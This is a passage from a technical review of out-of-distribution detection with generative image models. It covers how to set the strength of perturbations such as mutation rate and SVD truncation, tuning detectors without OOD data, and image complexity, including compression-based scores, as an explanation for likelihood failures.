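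Neither paper measures random variation well for all the methods. Choi and Chung averaged their main results over two training runs. A separate test of SVD truncation with four random seeds showed little variation at the best settings, but they published no such test for the other perturbations. The standard deviations in the 2021 brightness tests measure variation between brightness levels, not between training runs. A lead of 0.01, such as Gaussian blur's on TinyImageNet against SVHN, may therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.969 and 0.497.

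No one appears to have directly re-tested the four perturbations in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), uses damaged CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data to detect and doesn't train on them. Its method averaged 0.85 across many kinds of damage, compared with 0.59 for log-likelihood, and did worst on images with reduced contrast or artificial fog. The rankings of the perturbations as stand-ins still come from experiments from 2019 to 2021 with 32×32 images, and no one seems to have checked whether they hold for larger photographs or newer models.

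## How strong the perturbation should be, and how to choose it

Every perturbation has a strength that must be chosen: the mutation rate μ for random replacement, the number K of discarded terms for SVD truncation, and the kernel for Gaussian blur. If the perturbation is too weak, the stand-ins are practically ordinary training images and a detector learns little from them, but if it is too strong, they no longer resemble the OOD images or preserve the background.

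For the likelihood ratio, good settings of μ lie somewhere between the extremes of 0 and 1. At μ = 0, the background model is the main model trained a second time. The ratio contains only random differences between the two training runs, so its AUROC averages 0.5 over many such pairs. At μ = 1, the ratio ranks images exactly as likelihood alone does, which gives an AUROC of 0.089 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

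### What changes with the mutation rate

The earlier calculation for ideal models used μ = 0.3, but it works for any rate. If the main model gives a pixel's actual value the probability $p$, the pixel adds

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{(1-\mu)\,p + \mu/256}$$

bits to the ratio. Some examples:

| Probability under main model | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.32 | +0.51 |
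| 1/4,096 | −0.20 | −1.32 | −2.00 | −2.46 |
| 1/1,048,576 | −5.39 | −8.68 | −9.68 | −10.26 |

Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.3 more than triples the unwanted bonus for a predictable pixel but increases the penalty for an extremely surprising one by only 18%. The bonus for black pixels favours an average MNIST digit over an average piece of clothing by about 120 bits at μ = 0.3, but by only about 36 bits at μ = 0.1. By this calculation, weak noise should work better.

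In practice, though, two training runs of the same network give slightly different likelihoods, and at a low μ these random differences can hide the effect of the noise. Ren and colleagues got results on DNA that fit this when they tried 20 combinations of μ and λ, the coefficient of the L2 penalty in the background model's training loss. The table gives the AUROC on validation OOD data from 60 groups of bacteria that were not in the final test.

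| λ | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.747 | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

Without L2, the best rate was 0.2. At 0.01, which selects two or three letters in a sequence of 250, the ratio hardly beat guessing. Ren and colleagues explain that when μ and λ are both too small, the background model is too similar to the main model, and when both are too large, it fails to learn informative patterns. (Their sentence swaps the two symbols, but the table makes the intended reading clear.)

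L2 regularisation can replace most of the noise here. At μ = 0.01, raising λ from 0 to 10⁻⁴ increased the AUROC from 0.551 to 0.768, slightly above the best result with noise alone. So the background model doesn't need heavily perturbed training sequences, as long as something else prevents overfitting. Ren and colleagues cite Christopher Bishop's 1995 proof that adding noise to a network's inputs is equivalent to L2 regularisation under some conditions.

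The useful value of λ differs so much between models that copying it from another paper is pointless. λ was 10⁻⁴ for the DNA network and 100 for PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST. For Glow, Choi, Yoon and colleagues used 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.00005 on CIFAR-10.

### Two validation sets that disagree

For Fashion-MNIST, Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of μ and λ and compared them on two kinds of validation data. One was the letters of NotMNIST. The other was for designers who have no OOD images at all: Fashion-MNIST images with a mutation rate of 2%, which selects about 16 pixels per image. These are the AUROCs on each:

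| λ | NotMNIST, μ = 0.1 | NotMNIST, μ = 0.2 | NotMNIST, μ = 0.3 | Mutated, μ = 0.1 | Mutated, μ = 0.2 | Mutated, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

On NotMNIST, μ = 0.3 and λ = 100 work best. On the mutated clothing images, μ = 0.1 works best and λ = 10 and λ = 100 tie, so Ren and colleagues again used λ = 100. On MNIST, the actual test, the settings chosen on NotMNIST reached 0.996 in one run, and those chosen on the mutated images reached 0.958.

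Ren and colleagues conclude that the settings are easy to tune and that simulated OOD data give reasonable performance. Both choices are far better than likelihood alone. But at 0.958, the detector ranks 4.2% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%, about ten times as many. The three combinations that did best on one validation set, NotMNIST, did worst on the other, the mutated clothes. The combination chosen with the mutated clothes scored 0.414 on the letters in NotMNIST, which is worse than guessing.

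The Neyman–Pearson lemma may explain why tuning on the mutated clothes leads to a low rate. The best test for clothes with 2% noise compares an image's probability under a model of clean clothes with its probability under a model of clothes with 2% noise. Of the three rates tried, 0.1 is the closest to 0.02. If so, the tuning would mostly recover the noise level that the designer had put into the validation set, and the result would be weak evidence about digits or letters.

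On DNA, simulated data worked much better. Ren and colleagues mutated the validation sequences at a rate of 10%, and tuning on these simulated OOD sequences gave the same settings as tuning on real ones: μ = 0.2 without L2, and μ = 0.1 with λ = 10⁻⁴. The lemma's explanation fits only the second setting, where μ matches the mutation rate of the simulated sequences. Without L2, a background model with μ = 0.1 scored 0.744 on those sequences, below the 0.779 at μ = 0.2. Imperfect training may again be the reason.

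Six of the nine combinations scored below 0.5 on NotMNIST, and the best reached only 0.798, yet the detector with that best setting was almost perfect on MNIST. NotMNIST's letters aren't inherently hard to detect, since Xiao, Yan and Amit's VAE, trained on the same clothes, detected them with an AUROC of 0.943 from likelihood alone. Validation scores can therefore help identify a good setting and still be a poor guide to performance on other data. Similarly, a score of 0.996 on digits doesn't make the ratio a good detector of greyscale images in general.

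Some of the variation in the table is probably due to chance. The NotMNIST figures come from a single run, and at μ = 0.3 the AUROC on NotMNIST drops from 0.795 to 0.489 and then returns to 0.798 as λ increases, for no obvious reason. But μ = 0.3 was the best setting in most of the ten runs, so the preference for it is fairly well supported.

### The best rates for colour images and DNA

Ren and colleagues used greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 as validation OOD data for their CIFAR-10 model. The best rate μ was 0.1 in most runs, though they didn't publish the individual scores. Because the validation images were altered in-distribution images, reaching the AUROC of 0.931 on SVHN required no images from other datasets. This is the best evidence in the paper that a designer can tune μ without real OOD data. However, the choice of greyscale copies drew on earlier work by Nalisnick and colleagues,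 who had studied them in connection with the likelihood reversal.

With noise alone, the best rate was at the edge of the tested range in all three experiments:

| Training data | Rates tested | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DNA | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |

A rate of 0.4 might have worked even better for Fashion-MNIST, and 0.05 might have worked even better for CIFAR-10. The paper's general advice is to use a rate between 0.1 and 0.2, but its own best setting for Fashion-MNIST falls outside that range.

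In the two image results, random replacement alters a similar share of pixels despite the different rates, about 27% for a colour image at μ = 0.1 and 30% for a greyscale image at μ = 0.3. Perhaps this share is what matters, but with three rates and two datasets the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

How pixel values are input to the network may matter as much as μ. On Fashion-MNIST, mean AUROC was 0.936 with rescaled inputs and longer training, instead of 0.994. This drop was larger than the one caused by tuning on mutated images of clothes. On CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found that rescaling made the results more stable and kept it.

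### When the best strength depends on the OOD images

Choi, Yoon and colleagues varied the strength of two perturbations for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. Their results for the likelihood ratio, without L2, include these AUROCs:

| OOD images | SVD, K = 22 | SVD, K = 28 | Random, μ = 0.1 | Random, μ = 0.2 | Random, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.564 | 0.913 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.731 | 0.317 | 0.825 | 0.788 |
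| Fashion-MNIST | 0.832 | 0.655 | 0.514 | 0.783 | 0.716 |
| NotMNIST | 0.339 | 0.163 | 0.253 | 0.506 | 0.533 |
| Noise | 0.225 | 0.906 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mixture | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.379 | 0.610 | 0.615 |

Tuning K on MNIST gives 22, which scores 0.564 on SVHN, while tuning it on SVHN gives 28, which scores 0.731 on MNIST. Neither value is better in general, and the scores on the mixture, 0.514 and 0.536, don't show this difference.

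For random replacement, a rate of μ = 0.1 was clearly too weak to detect MNIST, while 0.2 and 0.3 gave similar results. The method failed on SVHN at all three rates.

RND is much less sensitive. Changing μ moved its AUROC by at most 0.008 on each of the eight kinds of OOD image. Changing K from 22 to 28 made a real difference only on Fashion-MNIST, where the AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.824. Choi, Yoon and colleagues write that detectors trained on perturbed images need "delicate hyper-parameter tuning", but their tables support this more for the ratio than for RND.

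They also chose their settings using MNIST, which was one of the test sets. They used μ = 0.2 because it beat 0.3 on MNIST, and for the comparison with their own score, ROSE, they picked the background models with the highest AUROC on MNIST. This makes the ratio look better on MNIST than it should, and it may have worsened the ratio's results on images that need another setting.

### How many singular values to drop

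For SVD-RND, Choi and Chung plotted performance on CIFAR-10 against K, mostly for values between 18 and 28. They later extended the curves to K = 5, 10 and 15, where the detector failed. They report that with so little truncation, the detector could not distinguish the original images from the truncated ones.

These settings remove little from the half-white, half-black test image used earlier. Dropping its 5 smallest singular values removes 0.2% of the total squared pixel value, dropping 10 removes 0.5%, dropping 15 removes 0.9%, and dropping 28 removes 5%. Photographs have different singular values, but the smallest ones usually account for very little of the total.

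An ideal predictor could detect truncation even at K = 5, because a truncated channel has a rank of at most 27 and an untouched photograph almost always has a higher one. But a real network responds similarly to nearly identical images, so it roughly averages its two targets and makes large errors on ordinary images.

Mild truncation isn't always useless, however. For the milder of the two copies of each TinyImageNet and LSUN image, Choi and Chung chose K from 8 to 14, which includes the K = 10 that failed on CIFAR-10 when used alone. Mild copies may help only alongside harsher ones, or they may suit TinyImageNet and LSUN better, but there are no results with a single mild copy on these datasets to show which.

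### Validation images from the test set

Choi and Chung chose K using the first 1,000 images of each OOD test set, so the setting of a detector for SVHN depended partly on SVHN images. They chose the settings for frequency truncation and Gaussian blur the same way.

Using OOD examples for tuning was common at the time. According to *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Liang and colleagues had validated the settings of ODIN, a well-known classifier-based detector, on OOD examples. Lee and colleagues then proposed replacing these with adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to mislead a network.

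*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) objects to a similar practice in visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures. It argues that choosing settings on the test data is a subtle form of overfitting that inflates the results and "defeats the purpose of the benchmark", which is to simulate not knowing what the test data will look like. The paper is about answering correctly on unfamiliar data rather than detecting it, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a detector of unknown images.

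Overfitting to the validation images is probably a small problem here, because Choi and Chung compared only eight values of K on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 images are enough to compare them fairly accurately. It matters more that the validation images show which kind of OOD data to expect. This information can be valuable, since in the VAE results above the right K for house numbers was wrong for digits.

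Choi and Chung also don't say whether the main SVD-RND results use one K for each in-distribution dataset or a different K for each OOD dataset. They show example images with the best settings for SVHN and for TinyImageNet separately. If K changed with the OOD dataset, a user would have to know what kind of OOD data to expect before choosing a detector.

The results therefore show that SVD-RND can detect house numbers after being tuned on a sample of them. This is a weaker result than detecting unknown data. Plain RND had no such setting to tune, so the comparison also somewhat favors SVD-RND, though tuning K can hardly explain a rise in the TNR from 0.008 to 0.969.

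### A rule for K based on effective rank

Choi and Chung also propose a way of choosing K without OOD data. It uses the log effective rank of an image, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread. For a channel with singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$, it is the entropy of their shares of the total:

$$\mathrm{LER} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t \log_2 s_t, \qquad s_t = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_N}.$$

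The effective rank is 2 to this power, and for a colour image they average over the channels. The striped image $S$ has one non-zero singular value, so its log effective rank is 0 and its effective rank is 1. The diagonal line $L$ has four equal non-zero singular values, so its log effective rank is 2 bits and its effective rank is 4. Blurring $L$ horizontally, as before, leaves its ordinary rank at 4 but lowers its effective rank to about 3.4.

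The rule makes $b$ truncated copies of every training image and spaces their log effective ranks evenly:

$$\mathrm{LER}_i = \left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{i-1}{b}\right)\mathrm{LER}_{\text{train}}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, b,$$

where $\mathrm{LER}_{\text{train}}$ is the average over the original training images. With four copies, the targets are 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of the original. For each target, the designer picks the K whose truncated images come closest to it on average.

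These percentages apply to the logarithm of the effective rank, so the effective rank itself falls faster. If the training images had an effective rank of 16, or 4 bits, the targets would be 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 bits, or effective ranks of 4, 5.7, 8 and 11.3.

The half-white, half-black image, for example, has a log effective rank of about 3.80 bits, so the rule's four targets are 1.90, 2.37, 2.85 and 3.32 bits. The closest matches are K = 27, 23, 19 and 11. These range from severe to mild truncation, which avoids the need to guess a single best strength.

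Choi and Chung compared the rule with their tuned detectors. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR.

| In-distribution against OOD | Rule, 3 copies | Rule, 4 copies | Tuned on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.827 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet | 0.836 | 0.959 | 0.952 |
| TinyImageNet against SVHN | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.991 |
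| TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.880 | 0.926 |
| TinyImageNet against CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.842 | 0.911 |

On CIFAR-10, the rule with four copies almost matched the tuned detector. On TinyImageNet the gap was larger, and the share of CIFAR-100 images the detector failed to reject rose from 8.9% with tuning to 15.8% with the rule. Plain RND rejected at most 0.3% of the OOD images on TinyImageNet, so the rule still achieved nearly all of the tuned detector's improvement over it.

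This comparison doesn't isolate the performance lost by giving up OOD data, because the tuned detector used only one truncated copy per image on CIFAR-10 and two on TinyImageNet. A tuned detector with four copies might have done better. Choi and Chung did keep total training about equal by making fewer passes through the data when they used more copies.

The rule also does not determine the number of copies. Going from three to four raised the TNR for CIFAR-10 against LSUN from 0.827 to 0.954 but lowered it for TinyImageNet against SVHN from 0.999 to 0.954. Choosing four copies because of this table means using OOD results again. On a new dataset, however, a designer can use four copies and the 50% starting point without fitting them to that dataset's OOD images.

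### Choosing a strength without OOD data

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the ranking of well-known detectors can change with the OOD dataset used to tune them. So even a designer who has some OOD images can't be sure that tuning on them will give the right settings.

They compared three substitutes for real OOD data: images of pure Gaussian noise, adversarial examples and classes held out of training. Noise and adversarial examples each have a strength that must also be chosen. Mondal and colleagues found that performance varied considerably with the noise level, so simulated data replace one unknown setting with another. Ren and colleagues' 2% mutation rate has the same problem.

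Holding out classes also involves a setting, the number of classes to leave out, but for most of the detectors the results varied only slightly with it. For CIFAR-10 the method works like this:

1. Hold out some of the ten classes at random and train a classifier on the others.
2. Treat the held-out classes as OOD, and repeat with other random choices.
3. Find the detector settings with the best average result over these choices.
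4. Do this for every number of held-out classes from one to five, and compare the resulting settings on newly drawn samples to choose the number.
5. Use the chosen settings with the original classifier, trained on all ten classes.

The benefit depended on how many settings a detector had. VRA, which has three, reached an AUROC of 0.747 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN when tuned on noise, 0.889 when tuned on adversarial examples and 0.915 when tuned on held-out classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with one setting scored between 0.924 and 0.925 whichever of these it was tuned on. Tuning several settings on noise can apparently fit a detector so closely to the noise that it fails on real images.

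Mondal and colleagues tested only detectors that build on classifiers. A designer could choose μ for the likelihood ratio in the same way, for example by leaving trousers and sandals out of Fashion-MNIST and training both generative models on the other eight classes. This would require many more training runs, as well as class labels, which the likelihood ratio doesn't otherwise need. Held-out classes also come from the same collection as the rest, with similar sharpness and contrast, so a rate chosen using them might work for unfamiliar clothes but fail on smoother or simpler images, such as house numbers.

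Another possibility is to learn from unlabelled images that the detector receives in use. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that stand-ins work well when they resemble the real anomalies. Their method needs a validation set $V$ that contains both normal images and anomalies, but nobody has to label which is which. A network turns each image into a short list of numbers $z$, and the method adjusts the perturbation to minimise

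$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in V} \Big(\lVert z - m_{\text{train}} \rVert + \lVert z - m_{\text{stand-in}} \rVert\Big),$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{stand-in}}$ are the averages for the training images and the stand-ins, after a rescaling of all the lists. The normal images in $V$ already lie near the training average. The sum therefore falls mainly when the stand-ins move closer to the anomalies.

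Yoo and colleagues demonstrated this on 41 detection tasks, using rotation and blanking out part of an image. The method requires a perturbation whose strength can vary smoothly. The width of a Gaussian blur would qualify, but K is a whole number and would need some approximation. A larger limitation is that the unlabelled images must already include the anomalies of interest, so the method can't prepare a detector for anomalies that haven't yet appeared.

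For a designer with no OOD images and no such stream, the published evidence supports SVD-RND with the effective-rank rule more than any particular mutation rate μ. The rule was tested on two in-distribution datasets, with three OOD datasets for each. No comparable evidence exists for choosing μ. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 favoured opposite ends of its range, and simulated data pointed to the wrong end for Fashion-MNIST.

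A designer who still wants to use random replacement can at least rule out rates that are too low, for example by training the main model twice and computing the ratio between the two copies on fresh in-distribution images. If the ratio to the background model varies no more than the ratio between the copies, the noise has had no measurable effect and μ should be higher. Rates that are too high are harder to rule out. It makes sense to try several different validation sets, such as greyscale copies, held-out classes and any available unrelated pictures, and to report the worst score along with the average.

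The designer can set the false-alarm rate without OOD data, because a threshold that accepts 95% of fresh in-distribution images gives a 5% false-alarm rate whatever OOD images appear later. The designer can also report the share of each artificial validation set that the detector rejects, but that share isn't an estimate of the rejection rate on unknown images. With the same settings, Ren and colleagues' ratio scored 0.989 on mutated clothes and 0.414 on letters.

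## Image complexity as the explanation

A generative model can also be used to compress images. If it gives an image a log-likelihood of −7,000 bits, a program that uses the model can store the image in about 7,000 bits. A high likelihood therefore means that the image is easy to predict, which may explain two of the failures described so far. A model trained on photographs learns to predict smooth areas very well. SVHN's images of house numbers have large smooth areas, and blurring makes CIFAR-10 photographs smoother, so both kinds of image could get a high likelihood for the same reason.

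### How closely likelihood follows simplicity

Serrà and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured the average negative log-likelihood per pixel value on many datasets:

| Dataset | Average cost per value |
|---|---|
| Constant colours | 0.25 |
| Omniglot | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 0.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.83 |
| SVHN | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (new images) | 2.21 |
| CelebA | 2.42 |
| TinyImageNet | 2.51 |
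| Random noise | 8.22 |

(The stated unit is bits, but the numbers are probably in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 2.21 nats would be 3.19 bits, which matches the 3.20 that Ren and colleagues measured for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10.)

The order runs from plain images to busy ones, with the training data in the middle. Sorting by compressed file size gives nearly the same order. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. A detector that flagged images with large files, without using the model, had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, compared with 0.083 for the likelihood. On CelebA, however, the AUROC was 0.414 for file size and about 0.62 for the likelihood, so the likelihood contains some information that file size does not.

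Serrà and colleagues also tried to vary complexity alone. They divided noise images into blocks, replaced each block with its average, and increased the block size until the whole image had one colour. The likelihood rose at every step. But averaging also reduces contrast. With blocks of 4×4 pixels, the standard deviation of the pixel values drops from about 74 to about 18, so the experiment doesn't separate complexity from contrast.

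Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood and by JPEG file size, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step.

They then retrained the models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood, which are mostly cluttered. The new rankings of the test images still correlated with the old ones, at 0.91 or higher for PixelCNN++ and 1.00 for Glow. Even a Glow trained on one complicated image produced a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89. A large number of simple training images therefore can't be the cause. Part of the effect comes from Glow's design, since its ranking before training already had a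 correlation of 0.48 with the final one. The untrained PixelCNN++ showed no such correlation, and training it on a single image did not produce a similar ranking.

Xiao and colleagues found exceptions to the claim by Serrà and colleagues that simple images always get the highest likelihoods. In two of their three models trained on Fashion-MNIST, constant images got lower likelihoods than new clothing images. With the VAE, the negative log-likelihood per value was 4.21 for constant images and 3.20 for clothes. A plain grey square is easy to describe, but it lacks the large areas of black background typical of Fashion-MNIST. Likelihood therefore depends on how predictable an image is to a particular model, and general simplicity is only an approximate guide to that.

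### Four meanings of "simple"

Compressed size, rank, frequency content and entropy often change together when we blur a photograph, but they measure different things. These 32×32 greyscale images separate the first three:

| Image | Rank | Fine detail | Bits needed to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal ramp from dark to light | 2 | Almost none | A few dozen |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 2 | Almost nothing else | A few dozen |
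| Diagonal line | 32 | Some | A few dozen |
| Vertical stripes of random brightness | 1 | Some | 256 |
| Random noise | 32 | A lot | 8,192 |

The checkerboard and the diagonal line are equally easy to describe, although one has low rank and the other has full rank.

The last column is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. No procedure can compute this in general. A lossless compressor gives an upper limit, which depends on the patterns the compressor can exploit. PNG predicts pixels from their neighbours and finds repeated sequences, so it stores a checkerboard very compactly, but a less suitable format might not.

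Entropy is a property of a source of images, not of a single image. A source that always sends the same noise picture has an entropy of zero, even though a compressor with no earlier copy of that picture needs about 8,192 bits to encode it. Entropy therefore predicts the average likelihood of a dataset, but does not directly predict which of two individual images will score higher.

### A compressor in place of the background model

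Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood by subtracting an image's compressed size. If the compressed file is $|C(x)|$ bits long and the image has $D$ pixel values, the score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - \frac{|C(x)|}{D}.$$

The score compares an image's code length under a model fitted to the training data with its code length under a general-purpose compressor. The model should save more bits relative to the compressor on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. A high score means a smaller saving, which suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

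Ren and colleagues measured the average negative log-likelihood of images under a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, and found 3.20 bits per value for photographs and 2.15 for house numbers. Suppose that a photograph compresses to 1,600 bytes and a house number to 1,000 (invented sizes). With 3,072 values per image, these sizes equal 4.17 and 2.60 bits per value.

| Image | Cost under the model | Compressed size | Score |
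|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3.20 | 4.17 | −0.97 |
| House number | 2.15 | 2.60 | −0.45 |

The model needs fewer bits for the house number but saves more bits on the photograph. The house number therefore gets the higher score, and the detector correctly ranks it as less familiar.

For models trained on CIFAR-10, the score computed with FLIF, the most efficient of the study's three compressors, had an AUROC on SVHN of 0.950 with Glow and 0.929 with PixelCNN++. The AUROC was 1.000 on constant images, MNIST and random noise. With PixelCNN++, it fell to 0.589 on TinyImageNet and 0.535 on CIFAR-100, which are more like CIFAR-10.

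Glow's results on similar datasets are higher partly because Serrà and colleagues compared the OOD images with the training images instead of with new CIFAR-10 images. When they treated new CIFAR-10 images as OOD, Glow's AUROC was 0.618, when it should have been 0.5. Its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore partly reflects the difference between images the model has and hasn't seen. The same check gave 0.514 for PixelCNN++, so its figures are more reliable.

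The score has no numerical settings, but it still requires a choice of compressor, which can matter as much as a mutation rate. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG 2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG 2000 was the best of the three at 0.974 and PNG the worst at 0.787. Choosing a compressor by its results on OOD images would bring back the tuning problem that the score was meant to avoid.

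The paper's evidence that larger models improve the score is also doubtful. The paper lists PNG as the compressor for all model sizes, but the largest model's results match those given elsewhere for FLIF. With PNG, the largest Glow scored 0.787 on SVHN, compared with 0.783 for a version with half as many steps per block.

### Testing the correction in reverse

If simple images cause the trouble, a detector also has to work when the training images are the simple ones. Likelihood alone works well in this case, because a model trained on house numbers gives photographs a low likelihood. Subtracting complexity can make detection worse. Suppose such a model needs 2.00 bits per value for a house number and 3.60 for a photograph. With the compressed sizes from the example, the scores are −0.60 and −0.57, so the subtraction reduces a useful difference of 1.60 bits per value to 0.03.

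Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Glow, using the original study's architecture. The compression score had an AUROC of only 0.518 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.633 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. Two 2026 papers repeated one or both tests with PNG. Kim and Yoon used Glow and ResFlow, and *The Signal in the Noise* used a continuous normalising flow, which transforms an image gradually instead of in a fixed number of layers.

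| Model | SVHN against CIFAR-10, likelihood | SVHN against CIFAR-10, compression score | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, likelihood | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (2020) | | 0.518 | | 0.633 |
| VAE (2020) | 0.982 | 0.524 | | |
| Glow (2026) | 0.992 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| ResFlow (2026) | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.341 |
| Continuous flow (2026) | 0.980 | 0.729 | | |

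In every row that includes both scores, the correction made detection worse, though sometimes only slightly. How much worse depends on the model. Complexity can't explain this difference, because Kim and Yoon used the same images and compressor for both models, yet Glow failed on one pair and ResFlow on the other.

The results for CelebA against SVHN differ even more. The compression score had an AUROC of 0.974 with Kim and Yoon's Glow, 0.800 with their ResFlow and 0.077 with the continuous flow in *The Signal in the Noise*. Neither paper explains why the score separates the two datasets almost perfectly in one experiment but nearly always ranks them the wrong way round in another.

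Random noise is the most complex kind of OOD image. Xiao and colleagues found that with VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, noise scored as more familiar than photographs, with an AUROC of 0.032 for PNG and 0.054 for JPEG 2000. They attribute this to the VAE's likelihoods, which differ too little between noise and photographs to outweigh the difference in file size. The likelihood gap was 1.86 per value with the VAE, 5.33 with Glow and 6.60 with PixelCNN.

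Mixed units may be a simpler cause. The VAE's average negative log-likelihood on noise was 5.98 per value, supposedly in bits. No model can average fewer than 8 bits on values drawn independently and uniformly from 256 possibilities, so this figure is probably in nats, and the paper also reports the gap as "1.86 nats". If the score combined likelihoods in nats with file sizes in bits, it subtracted too much for complex images. This could have caused or worsened the failure on noise and the VAE's result in the reversed test. The 2026 results on Glow show that the reversed test can fail badly anyway.

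Lu and colleagues raise a different objection. They combined Glow's likelihood with JPEG size and found that the combined score still ranked CIFAR-10 images by simplicity, correlating at 0.96 with JPEG size alone. But they define JPEG complexity as the negative file length and label the combination "Glow+JPEG complexity". If they added the two, as the label suggests, they doubled the advantage of simple images instead of removing it, and their result does not test the compression score.

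### Why invisible noise reverses the ranking

Lu and colleagues' experiment with faint noise, which pushed SVHN's likelihood under Glow below that of CIFAR-10, was a test of an older explanation. Nalisnick and colleagues had approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average image. If $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the OOD and in-distribution images, and the two datasets have similar averages, the difference between their mean log-likelihoods is roughly

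$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\right).$$

Lower pixel variance can't be the main reason SVHN gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. SVHN does have the lower variance, 0.05023 against 0.06262, and this should raise its likelihood because log-likelihood usually curves downwards around the average image. But the noise reversed the ranking while raising SVHN's variance by only 0.00004, about 0.3% of the gap.

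Entropy explains the reversal much better. Kim and Yoon use a standard result, the entropy power inequality, to calculate how much noise must add. If images have an entropy of $h$ bits per value and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ grey levels, the new entropy is at least

$$h' \ge \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(2^{2h} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right).$$

Whatever its training data, a model needs at least 2.75 bits per value on average to store Lu and colleagues' noise of about 1.6 grey levels exactly. The noise alone therefore takes more space than the clean house-number images, for which Glow needed 2.39 bits per value in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment.

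The formula also predicts roughly the noise level at which the reversal is complete. If we assume SVHN has an entropy of 2 bits per value, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (2.55 grey levels) raises the minimum code length to 3.49 bits per value, just above Glow's 3.46 for CIFAR-10 photographs. In Kim and Yoon's experiment with noisy SVHN images, the AUROC came close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

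Resizing images can unintentionally have a similarly large effect. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the CelebA images, and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images instead. The detector was apparently responding to the blur that enlarging causes.

### Adding more noise to less familiar images

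A detector can't add noise only to the OOD images, because it doesn't know which they are. Kim and Yoon get around this by estimating familiarity first. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), needs no stand-ins and works as follows:

1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting features in a memory bank.
2. Compare a new image's features with all the stored ones and take the highest cosine similarity, $\lambda$.
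3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to the new image.
4. Use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of about 5 grey levels, while one with a similarity of 0.80 gets about 20. The extra noise lowers the likelihood of the less familiar image.

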